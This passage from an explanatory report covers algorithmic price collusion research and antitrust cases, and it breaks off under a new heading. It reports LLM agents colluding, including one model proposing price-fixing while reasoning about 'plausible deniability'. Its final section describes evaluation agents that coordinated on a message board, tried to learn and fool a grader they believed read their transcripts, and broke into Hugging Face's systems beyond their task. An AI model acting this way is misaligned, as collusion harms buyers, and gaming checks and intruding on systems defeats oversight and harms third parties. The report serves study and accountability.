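| $1.92 (monopoly) | 36 | $33.75 | 1 |

For the middle row, the calculation is (32.30 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.87. Buyers pay 21% more than under competition, and 17 of the 100 leave without buying, compared with 6 under competition.

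The middle row is typical. The index averaged 0.85 in the main experiment and stayed between roughly 0.7 and 0.9 when the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, which is still far from competition.

At a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or eight years for a shop that changes its prices every five minutes, although prices began to rise much earlier. Frick (2026) found in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that a newer type of learning program could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six months at the same pace.

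### Forcing one program to cut its price

Calvano and colleagues tested why neither program undercuts the other, since a record of high prices doesn't explain it. They waited until a pair of programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both carry on as they had learned. This is the same kind of test as restarting an agent with one thing changed, but it is easier here because a program's table contains all of its behaviour.

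The other program responded by cutting its own price. Suppose both sellers charge $1.78 and the experimenter forces one down to $1.58. In that round, the seller forced to cut earns $35.46 instead of $32.30, a gain of $3.16. In the next round, its rival drops to about $1.54, and it charges about $1.55 itself. It now earns roughly $25, so it has already lost more than twice what it gained. Prices climbed back over the following rounds, and in most cases the price war ended after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut left the program worse off, typically by 3–4% of its total discounted profit.

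Calvano and colleagues had further reasons to call this punishment. After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices before raising them again, which would be odd for a system simply returning to its usual prices. Punishment also tended to be harsher where profits were higher. Prices fell most of the way to the competitive level when the researchers removed the programs' memory, which made punishment impossible, or set them to give little weight to future profits, which made it pointless.

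Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern of price war and recovery, but dispute that it shows punishment. They examined the programs after switching learning off and concluded that the return to high prices is not a selective response to cheating. In their account, the pattern deters only a price cut that no profit-maximising seller would choose, and high prices last because the programs never try the cuts that would be profitable.

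Some of the original results fit this reading. In 92% of sessions, a pair returned to its usual prices from every possible starting point, and the response was much the same when both programs had cut their prices together as when only one had. A response that doesn't depend on which program cut its price is a poor match for punishing a cheat. On the other hand, Calvano and colleagues calculated each program's best possible strategy against its rival, and found that the programs were losing only about 0.2% of their profit on average by not following it, and nothing in about half the sessions. So there is strong evidence that forced price cuts are usually unprofitable, but weaker evidence that the programs have learned to enforce a cartel.

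An investigator can classify the harm as emergent on either account, at least until the operator notices what the program is doing and decides to keep it. The table predicts one seller's profit and has no entry for what buyers lose, so the program did not intend that loss under the definition of Ward and colleagues, which is based on the agent's own model of the world. The operator asked only for profit. The dispute matters more for the remedy, because a ban on retaliation would do little about prices that do not depend on it.

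### High prices by mistake, and without threats

A program can also overcharge because it has learned badly. Calvano and colleagues cite earlier work on "collusion by mistake" among programs that leave competitors out of their estimates of demand. Such a program underestimates how readily customers respond to price and charges too much. They also cite a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs kept output low and prices high even though they had no memory, gave no weight to future profits, and had no means of punishing one another.

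Too little exploration may be the main cause of high prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes a study in which Q-learning programs that explored enough showed no collusion. It also notes that there is no evidence sellers commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The amount of exploration cannot be the whole explanation, because Calvano and colleagues found the highest profits when exploration was extensive. What a program learns from each round also matters. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), experiments published in 2022 found prices near monopoly when programs learned only from the prices they had actually charged, and competitive prices when programs also calculated what other prices would have earned. A program of the first kind can keep its price high because it gets no information about what a lower price would earn.

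*Learning to Charge More* also proves that Q-learning sellers can get permanently stuck at high prices even when their strategies include no punishment, and it warns that tests for punishment can miss such cases. Frick's faster programs kept prices high both with and without punishment. In 36% of his simulations, learned punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In simulations where no punishment supported the high prices, the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, too little for a learning program to notice easily.

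Pricing programs can keep prices high without making mistakes or threats. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied a market in which one seller uses a no-regret program, which is guaranteed, over time, to earn about as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. The second seller chooses the pricing policy that earns the most against that program. Prices end up near the monopoly level even if the second seller can only draw its prices at random from a fixed distribution, and so cannot react to its rival or threaten it. Because the second seller often charges a high price, the learning program finds that it can do so too, and both are competently pursuing their own revenue. An investigator who ran the forced-cut test on the second seller would see no retaliation and might wrongly clear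 the market.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is scarcer because sellers rarely disclose what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt, lasting changes in the aspects of a station's pricing that software should affect. Most of the changes they found clustered around the time the software spread.

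Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software in response to local market changes that also affect its profits. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. A headquarters decides for many stations at once, so local conditions at any one station should matter much less.

Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that margins rose by 9% on average in markets with more than one station, and by 28% in two-station markets where both adopted. When only one of the two adopted, average margins in the market did not change. These percentages are less certain than the overall pattern, which appears in the later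 published study.

That pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, a station with no competitors should have benefited too. The pattern is much weaker evidence of how competition weakened, because nobody could force one station to cut its price and watch how the station across the road responded, as Calvano and colleagues could with the sellers in their simulation. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, also discuss in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) the possibility that a shared software supplier coordinates the sellers who use it. That would involve a person's decision, so the harm would no longer be emergent. The researchers knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the brands or suppliers.

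### Language models that set prices

A language model's training text already covers price wars, so the model does not need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn about them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents built on GPT-4 into the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues had used. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents still settled on prices above the competitive level.

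How high the agents set prices depended on wording that most shop owners would think harmless. Prices were higher when the instructions warned the agents not to take actions that would undermine profitability than when the instructions reminded them that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. An operator who wrote the profitability warning would not have been thinking of a cartel, and would be hard to blame for the result. He would be easier to blame if he tried ten versions, saw that one of them stopped the agents from competing, and kept it for that reason. The transcripts of those trials would then be evidence of what he knew.

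Fish and her co-authors also looked for the agents' reasons by examining how an agent's price followed its rival's earlier prices, reading the plans that the agents wrote, and restarting agents with altered plans. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises their findings that the agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation, and that their behaviour after a cut resembled punishment. This evidence is suggestive, but less direct than a test that forces a price cut. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how sellers would react to being undercut, which high prices alone do not show. Two prices can also move together because both agents are reacting to the same history.

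Later experiments have made it harder to generalise about how language models set prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), prices ranged from nearly monopolistic to competitive depending on how the agents were set up. In the competitive set-ups, agents received a summary of past prices and could see what rivals were charging, which seemed to make it harder for them to coordinate on high prices. Pairing agents with different goals can also make high prices harder to sustain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired an agent that pursued long-run profit with one told to maximise only its immediate profit. The first agent settled at $1.65, below the collusive benchmark of $1.80. In its reasoning, it described this price as the best way of "avoiding price wars with the opponent".

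Remarks like that, which the learning programs of 2020 did not produce, are an unreliable guide to whether an agent's prices are competitive. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. They checked separately whether a model's stated aim matched its conduct and whether its written reasoning matched what drove its prices. The most collusive model was accurate about its cooperative aim but misdescribed how it arrived at its prices. The model whose written reasoning best matched its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. Reading the chain of thought can therefore expose a plan to cooperate, but prices may be above the competitive level even when the chain of thought is accurate and contains no such plan.

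### Claude Fable 5 and the vending machines

The sellers in these pricing games could influence each other only through prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, also lets its agents email each other. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and try to make as much money as they can. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 played against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none.

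In one game, Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later it considered proposing a pricing agreement to a competitor, reasoning that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization" and offered "plausible deniability". It then pursued price-fixing. Anthropic has since cited Fable 5's rationalising of price-fixing in a business test as an example of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions.

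By the counterfactual test, Fable 5 intended the agreement it proposed, because it would have had no reason to propose one if Owen had been certain to keep his prices high anyway. The agreement would make money through higher prices for customers. The case is therefore neither tacit collusion nor emergent harm. The model also acted on its plan, which is better evidence than a stray line of reasoning. Its operator had asked it only to make money, so the finding concerns the agent and not the people who ran it.

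These results are limited evidence about real shops because Fable 5 knew it was in a simulation. It sometimes used this as an excuse, for instance when it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. The number of games was also small. In further business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to coordinate because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails that tried to do so was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

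The tendency to collude varies greatly between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times but never took part, although it still lied to suppliers. An investigator would therefore need to test the exact model that set the prices, because results from a newer model by the same developer could be misleading.

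### An audit that does not ask about intention

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that does not require knowing why prices are high. The test uses data that a seller's own program can record to measure the seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by pricing differently. A seller that competes well has little regret, because it has found the best price given what its rivals charge. Sellers holding prices above the competitive level have more regret, because each could have earned more in the same round by undercutting the others.

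The log must contain the prices the program charged, the sales or profits that followed, and the probability with which the program picked each price. The auditor needs the probabilities to estimate what a different price would have earned in a given round, which no log records directly. If the program sometimes picks a price at random, the results from rounds in which it picked $1.58 are a fair sample of what that price would have earned in the other rounds. The auditor gives more weight to results from rarely chosen prices, so that each price counts as if the program had charged it in every round.

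Suppose one of the sellers charging $1.78 tries $1.58 in a random tenth of its rounds while its rival stays at $1.78. In the log, its profit averages $32.30 a round at the higher price and $35.46 at the lower one. By charging $1.78, the seller passes up $3.16 a round, about 10% of its profit, and would fail a strict audit. It couldn't use the threat of later retaliation by its rival as a defense, because the audit compares prices within the same round, which makes it useful against tacit collusion. The seller would also fail if the two had agreed on these prices by email or learned them by mistake.

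A failed audit therefore does not show which of these happened, and a seller whose program is merely incompetent can fail. This is a serious drawback if the audit is used to support punishment. It matters less if failing leads to an order to fix the program, since a seller that overcharges by mistake would make more money by correcting it. Sellers can also pass while charging well above cost. At $1.47, both sellers would pass with a 47% markup, because that is the competitive price in a market with only two sellers.

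Some collusive sellers could also pass the audit, because a program that has never tried a lower price has no record of what it would have earned at that price. A sequel, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), deals with such gaps by assuming the highest regret consistent with the data. It also explains why the auditor should examine each price a seller charged separately, and not just compare the whole record with the best single price. A seller can do well on the simpler comparison while a rival manipulates it into charging high prices, much as in the market without threats that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe.

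False costs are harder to deal with. The auditor needs to know a seller's cost per item to calculate its profit, so a seller that exaggerates its costs can make its high prices look sensible. In the example, a seller that claimed a cost of about $1.35 per item instead of $1 would appear to be charging exactly the right price at $1.78, and its regret would vanish. The sequel suggests that a regulator should decide what range of costs is reasonable for the trade. A seller could still exaggerate within that range, so how strict the audit is depends on how well the regulator knows the business.

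## Rent and hotel pricing software in court

Many landlords and hotels now license their pricing software from the same supplier as their competitors. Tenants and hotel guests in several American states have sued, arguing that these businesses formed a cartel through the supplier. Judges have had to decide what distinguishes such a cartel from businesses that simply bought the same product.

### Why competition law looks for an agreement

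Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 American statute against cartels, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts read it as requiring an agreement, so even very high prices do not violate it if competitors have not agreed to fix them. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about Atlantic City hotels, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a conscious commitment to a common scheme. An agreement among competitors to fix prices is illegal in itself, so the plaintiff need not show that it was unreasonable.

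The requirement protects sellers who only watch each other's prices. In a town with two petrol stations, neither gains much by cutting its price, because the other will see the new sign and quickly match it. Both may therefore charge more than stations in a city. A court that punished them would have to set their prices or order them to ignore each other's. So plaintiffs who lack direct proof of an agreement must show more than parallel conduct. Judges look for "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, behaviour that would be irrational in a competitive market, or signs that the sellers exchanged assurances.

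This means the law largely doesn't cover emergent collusion. A plaintiff who proved that two sellers' programs had learned to keep prices high, as the programs in Calvano and colleagues' study did, would still have no agreement to show a court.

### A cartel that wrote code, and a message from a booking system

The case of David Topkins was easier because he and his competitors had agreed on prices, which is illegal with or without software. In April 2015 the Justice Department announced that Topkins, a former executive of a company that sold posters online, would plead guilty to fixing prices on Amazon Marketplace and pay a $20,000 fine. The charging document, the Justice Department's *Information*, describes commercially available software that collected competitors' prices and applied rules set by each seller. According to *Price-fixing on Amazon Marketplace targeted by US antitrust enforcers*,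 by the law firm CMS, the competitors first agreed on prices for particular posters. Topkins then developed an algorithm to carry out the agreement, and the others adopted it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a less direct arrangement in *Eturas* (2016). Lithuanian travel agencies sold package tours through a shared booking system, Eturas. According to Steptoe's *Cartel liability in the online space requires more than a sent e-mail*, in August 2009 the system's operator asked some agencies what discount they wanted. It then sent a message announcing a cap on discounts and changed the software to apply it. Lithuania's competition authority later fined 30 travel businesses more than €1.5 million in total.

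The CJEU held that if an agency knew of the message, a court could presume that it had joined unlawful coordination. The agency could rebut this by showing that it had publicly distanced itself, reported the plan to the authorities, or consistently given discounts above the cap. But Wolters Kluwer's *Inadvertent collusion in e-commerce* points out that proof that the operator sent the message does not establish that an agency read it. An agency's silence is good evidence of consent only if the agency knew there was something to object to. *Eturas* does not settle what an owner knows when only its program has read the message.

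### RealPage and the landlords' private data

RealPage is the largest American supplier of commercial software for setting apartment rents. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar, worked. They collected data on rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts from the software that landlords use to run their buildings. AIRM used models trained on private data to predict how likely people were to apply for an apartment or renew a lease. When recommending a landlord's rents, both products also used confidential data from that landlord's competitors.

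Such data reveals far more than a public listing, which gives only the rent a landlord hopes to get. A signed lease shows what a tenant agreed to pay, and a forecast of empty flats suggests that a competitor may soon have to cut its prices.

The Justice Department alleged that the landlords unlawfully agreed to share this data and to use the software to align their prices. It said that rules called guardrails overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents up, and that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings. It also cited a saying, used by both RealPage and landlords, that a rising tide raises all ships.

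RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025. Its main terms are:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may use public data and the landlord's own private data, but generally not private data from competitors. A narrow exception lets a building without two years of records borrow data from another metropolitan area.
- RealPage may train its models on competitors' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. Its existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on such data may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
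- Any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and each landlord must choose its own. RealPage may not make it harder to reject a recommendation.
- RealPage may not survey landlords for private data or host discussions based on it. A monitor will check its compliance for three years, and it must help the government pursue the remaining landlords.

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) was reached without a trial and contains no admission of wrongdoing. The court had not yet approved it when the government published its *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* in 2026, but RealPage had agreed to follow the terms in the meantime.

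Several landlords have also settled. *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (Fowler, 2026) reported that a judge approved Greystar's settlement in March. *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (MLex, 2026) reported a $7 million settlement between LivCor and nine states in June. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explained a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge in July. These settlements do not establish what the landlords intended.

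The RealPage terms block the main way one landlord's confidential data could affect another's rents, but they do not limit how high a program may learn to set rents using public information. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiments kept prices high using only the prices each seller had charged in the previous round, so a learning program could comply with every term and still overcharge tenants.

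### One supplier, two hotel cases

Cendyn supplies pricing software to casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City, and guests in both cities sued. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss. At that stage, judges assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and ask whether they plausibly amount to a violation, so neither court made findings about how the software worked.

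Both groups of plaintiffs originally alleged a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy in which Cendyn was the hub, the hotels were the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels formed the rim. The Las Vegas plaintiffs dropped this claim on appeal and argued only that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together raised prices.

The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because each contract left the hotel free to undercut its competitors. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a later check-out, but they still compete for the same guests. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the court noted in a footnote that such sharing might have changed its analysis. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

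The Atlantic City plaintiffs alleged that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private prices and occupancy figures, that the program combined them with competitors' figures to recommend room rates, and that every hotel knew the others were taking part. The trial judge had wanted more detail about how the program did this. The Third Circuit replied that plaintiffs could not be expected to explain secret software before they had a chance to examine it. That seems fair, but it means nobody has yet tested the data-sharing allegation, which is the most important in the case.

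The two cases therefore came out differently mainly because of what the plaintiffs alleged and which claims they kept. The different outcomes do not show that Cendyn's software worked differently in Atlantic City than in Las Vegas.

Outside groups filed briefs in both cases. The American Antitrust Institute argued in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the Las Vegas ruling would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny. In the Atlantic City case, the International Center for Law & Economics asked the Third Circuit whether petrol stations that used the same spreadsheet formulas would be breaking the law. The court answered that they would not, because stations using separate spreadsheets do not pool private data or set prices through a single decision-maker.

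### What Yardi's source code showed

Yardi, another supplier of rent software, has faced similar claims in two courts. In December 2024, Judge Robert Lasnik of the Western District of Washington refused to dismiss a case brought by tenants, *Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc*. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's account of the ruling, promoting the software as a way to raise rents could count as an invitation to landlords, who accepted it by giving Yardi their confidential data. Multifamily Dive quotes Lasnik as saying that the use of an intermediary "does not preclude the existence of an agreement". Holland & Knight (2024) saw an emerging consensus that a claim can proceed if users knowingly contributed sensitive data to be used in setting everyone's prices.

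In the second case, *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, Judge Michael Markman of the Alameda County Superior Court in California was able to check whether the data was actually shared, because both sides agreed to investigate that question first and Yardi handed over its source code. He found that the program, Revenue IQ, could not use the confidential rents that one landlord entered to recommend prices to another. His order, attached to the court's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), ended the case in Yardi's favour in October 2025.

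The program did use some information about competitors, which Yardi's agents obtained by telephoning landlords and pretending to be prospective tenants. Markman accepted that rents gathered this way could be commercially sensitive, but a landlord tricked into revealing a rent has not agreed to share it. The tenants then argued that the program's data didn't matter, because the landlords had accepted an invitation to adopt the program together and avoid competing. Markman found no evidence of such an agreement and held that choosing the same software as a competitor is not itself a violation.

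The source code was much better evidence than an executive's assurance or a sales brochure because it showed what the program could do. It could not show what landlords had said to each other, and the tenants had no other evidence of that.

Yardi is now relying on its code in the Washington case as well, according to *Yardi Looks To Calif. Win In Wash. Rent-Fixing Suit* (Dixon, 2025). In March 2026, the tenants were opposing Yardi's request for an early victory (Law360, *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*). Later that month, Lasnik dismissed ten out-of-state defendants because his court had no jurisdiction over them (Bloomberg Government, *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties*, 2026).

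### New laws in California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, makes it easier to start a case. A plaintiff suing under the state's main antitrust statute must still allege facts that make an agreement plausible, but no longer needs facts that tend to rule out independent action. The law also defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. It bans using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was already illegal. It also bans using or distributing one while coercing another business into adopting the recommended price, and a plaintiff does not need to prove a conspiracy among competitors to show that violation.

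AB 325 would probably not have helped the tenants in *Mach*. Their complaint had already survived an early challenge, and they lost because they had no evidence of an agreement. The law's new pleading rule does not lower the standard of proof once both sides have gathered their evidence.

New York's law on rent algorithms, in force since December 2025, changes what plaintiffs must prove. It covers software that collects prices or similar information from two or more landlords, processes it, and recommends rents or other terms. If a landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents using its recommendations, the law treats this as an unlawful agreement, even if the landlord never made an agreement with its competitors. The law covers historical data and the training of algorithms, so software that meets the terms of the RealPage settlement could still be illegal to use in New York.

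Neither New York's law nor California's clearly covers two sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high by tracking each other's prices. New York's applies only to rented homes and to software that gathers information from several landlords. California's still requires an agreement or coercion.

### Evidence of an agreement

Courts have disagreed about some of the same facts.

| Evidence | Why it may point to an agreement | Why it may not be enough |
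|---|---|---|
| Competitors' private data goes into one program | The Third Circuit saw few legitimate reasons to let competitors benefit from such data | Exchanging information is not automatically illegal, and in *Mach* the code ruled it out |
| Hotels accept 90% of recommendations | The Third Circuit thought it suggested a shared commitment | The Ninth Circuit noted that a hotel may simply trust the advice or find it convenient |
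| The supplier promises to prevent price wars | A Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" | In *Mach*, boasts about raising rents did not show that Yardi shared clients' data |
| The supplier discourages departures from its prices | Cendyn allegedly scored hotels on how often they overrode the program | The Ninth Circuit found hotels free to set their own prices, although overrides needed permission |
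| Competitors all use the same software | Continued use can count as parallel conduct | Both appeals courts required more than this |

The 90% figure comes from Cendyn's own marketing, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what happened the other 10% of the time. Hotels that mostly overrode the program to charge less were still competing, but the figure would be far more suspicious if they overrode it only to charge more. The scoring of overrides is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a low score from a software supplier need not cost a hotel anything unless the supplier or the other hotels act on it. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, a program that cut its price lost money when its competitor responded.

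The Atlantic City plaintiffs also argued that casino hotels have more reason than ordinary hotels to cut prices and fill rooms, because their guests gamble. Suppose a hotel sells 100 rooms at $150 and considers charging $130. It would give up $2,000 on rooms it could sell anyway. An ordinary hotel would need 16 extra guests to make up the loss, ignoring the cost of serving them. A casino hotel whose guests each lose $120 at the tables would need only 8. Yet according to the plaintiffs, the casino hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The Third Circuit said it could think of no explanation for such behaviour except collusion.

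That was too strong. Overall consumer prices rose by about a seventh over those three years, and a hotel may earn more from fewer guests at higher rates. The Ninth Circuit had considered a similar change of strategy in Las Vegas and observed that firms are expected to maximise profit. One defendant, the Hard Rock, doesn't fit the pattern, because its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose. The figures justify examining the hotels' records and the software, but they would not prove a conspiracy at trial.

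Courts have dismissed other claims that alleged less. *CoStar Hotel Reports Lack Data For Price-Fixing, Judge Says* (Beck, 2025) describes the dismissal of a case over industry reports that hotels used to compare their performance. The judge distinguished such reports from software that recommends rents. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing* covers a July 2025 dismissal by a federal court in California, which found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged even parallel conduct.

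### Should learned collusion be illegal without an agreement?

One argument for extending liability beyond agreements is that buyers pay the same inflated price whether sellers agreed on it or their programs learned it. Another is that software makes collusion easier. The Third Circuit quotes a 1993 Supreme Court opinion saying that firms coordinating without an agreement must rely on "uncertain and ambiguous signals". Programs can watch prices constantly and respond within minutes, which makes those signals much easier to read. The seller also chooses the program, can test it before use, and keeps the extra profit. If only agreements are illegal, a firm that wants high prices has a reason to let its software collude and avoid asking how it works.

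The main argument against liability is that it is hard to say what the seller did wrong. A firm that sets its own prices after looking at public ones is doing what competition law is normally meant to encourage. An order to stop responding to competitors would also stop it from matching their price cuts. Better programs don't always help sellers collude, either. The Third Circuit cites research by Miklós-Thal and Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts can increase the temptation to undercut a competitor when customers are willing to pay a lot. A court would also have to decide what the competitive price should have been, and if it guessed too low, it would punish ordinary sellers in markets with few competitors.

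These objections are much stronger against fines and damages than against an order to change a program. An audit of the kind Hartline and colleagues propose could support such an order. Punishment is easier to justify once a seller has learned that its program is suppressing competition and keeps using it. *Eturas* is a partial model, because the agencies that knew of the cap and did nothing could be presumed to have joined in. But those agencies had been told about a restriction on the whole booking system, while a shop owner who discovers that her own program never undercuts the shop next door may know nothing about how her neighbour sets prices.

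## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In the pricing cases, courts looked for an agreement and often found none. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left tens of thousands of messages, many of them about what to attack and who should do which part. OpenAI, which ran the agents, had not asked them to attack Hugging Face and did not learn what they had done until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

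Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was the agents' developer, operator and principal, because it had built the models and was running them in a test for its own purposes. This makes the case simpler than many others in one respect, since the agents had no separate customer whose wishes might have mattered.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system spent a weekend moving through part of the company's production systems, working from many short-lived machines. It took credentials and reached some internal datasets. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

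Hugging Face first used commercial AI models to investigate the intrusion, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and had agents read a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gave a fuller account. An accompanying replay grouped 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July into about 6,280 clusters.

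Anyone reading that log would have seen a deliberate attack. The intruder collected credentials, used each system it entered to reach the next, and kept going for days. A faulty program might send the same request two hundred times, but it would not do all of this. Hugging Face also thought some of the actions were decoys. But hundreds of agents trying different things would take many actions that led nowhere, so some of the apparent decoys may have been failed attempts.

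The log recorded only what reached Hugging Face's systems, so it left out the agents' task, instructions and reasoning. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open one without restrictions. Both suggestions imply that a person wanted the attack. The company did notice that the agents seemed to run on software built for security research, but this was equally consistent with a laboratory test and with a criminal using that software.

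### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI had the missing evidence but did not know it. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Before releasing a model, developers use such tests to find out how dangerous it could be. OpenAI ran the test in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability.

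OpenAI's technical report describes how the company linked the intrusion to its own agents. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led its staff to unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which they traced to ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they told Hugging Face so it could cancel them.

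Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials while responding to its own intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Two unrelated intruders could conceivably have stolen the same credentials, but it is very unlikely that they would also have shared a storage account and left traces of the same OpenAI server. OpenAI made the incident public the next day.

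The matching records were enough to identify the agents but not their motives. Willison's word "accidental" describes OpenAI's position well enough, but whether it also describes what the agents did depends on what was in their transcripts.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine those transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, and a copy of the message board that the agents had set up, which held over 70,000 messages and files. They published their results on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

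OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95% of those later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its own version had never been solved by any model.

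On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found a way to leave a message where other agents could read it, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board.

The agents quickly found a shortcut to the right answers. But a paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that a grader would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had not solved the task in the intended way, so they tried to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it. Some hoped that Hugging Face might store records of other test runs, or even part of the scoring system.

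One agent obtained working credentials on 10 July, and the next morning it extracted data from one of Hugging Face's servers. Other agents then stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and copied four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

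The agents were trying to defeat a check on their transcripts, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set up a grader that read them. An agent could therefore have submitted the answer from the shortcut and passed.

A false belief is often evidence of an accident, but this one concerned only whether the attack was necessary, not who owned the systems or whether the agents had permission to enter them. A student who breaks into an office to steal an exam paper has still broken in on purpose, even if the paper is somewhere else.

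### Why they joined the attack

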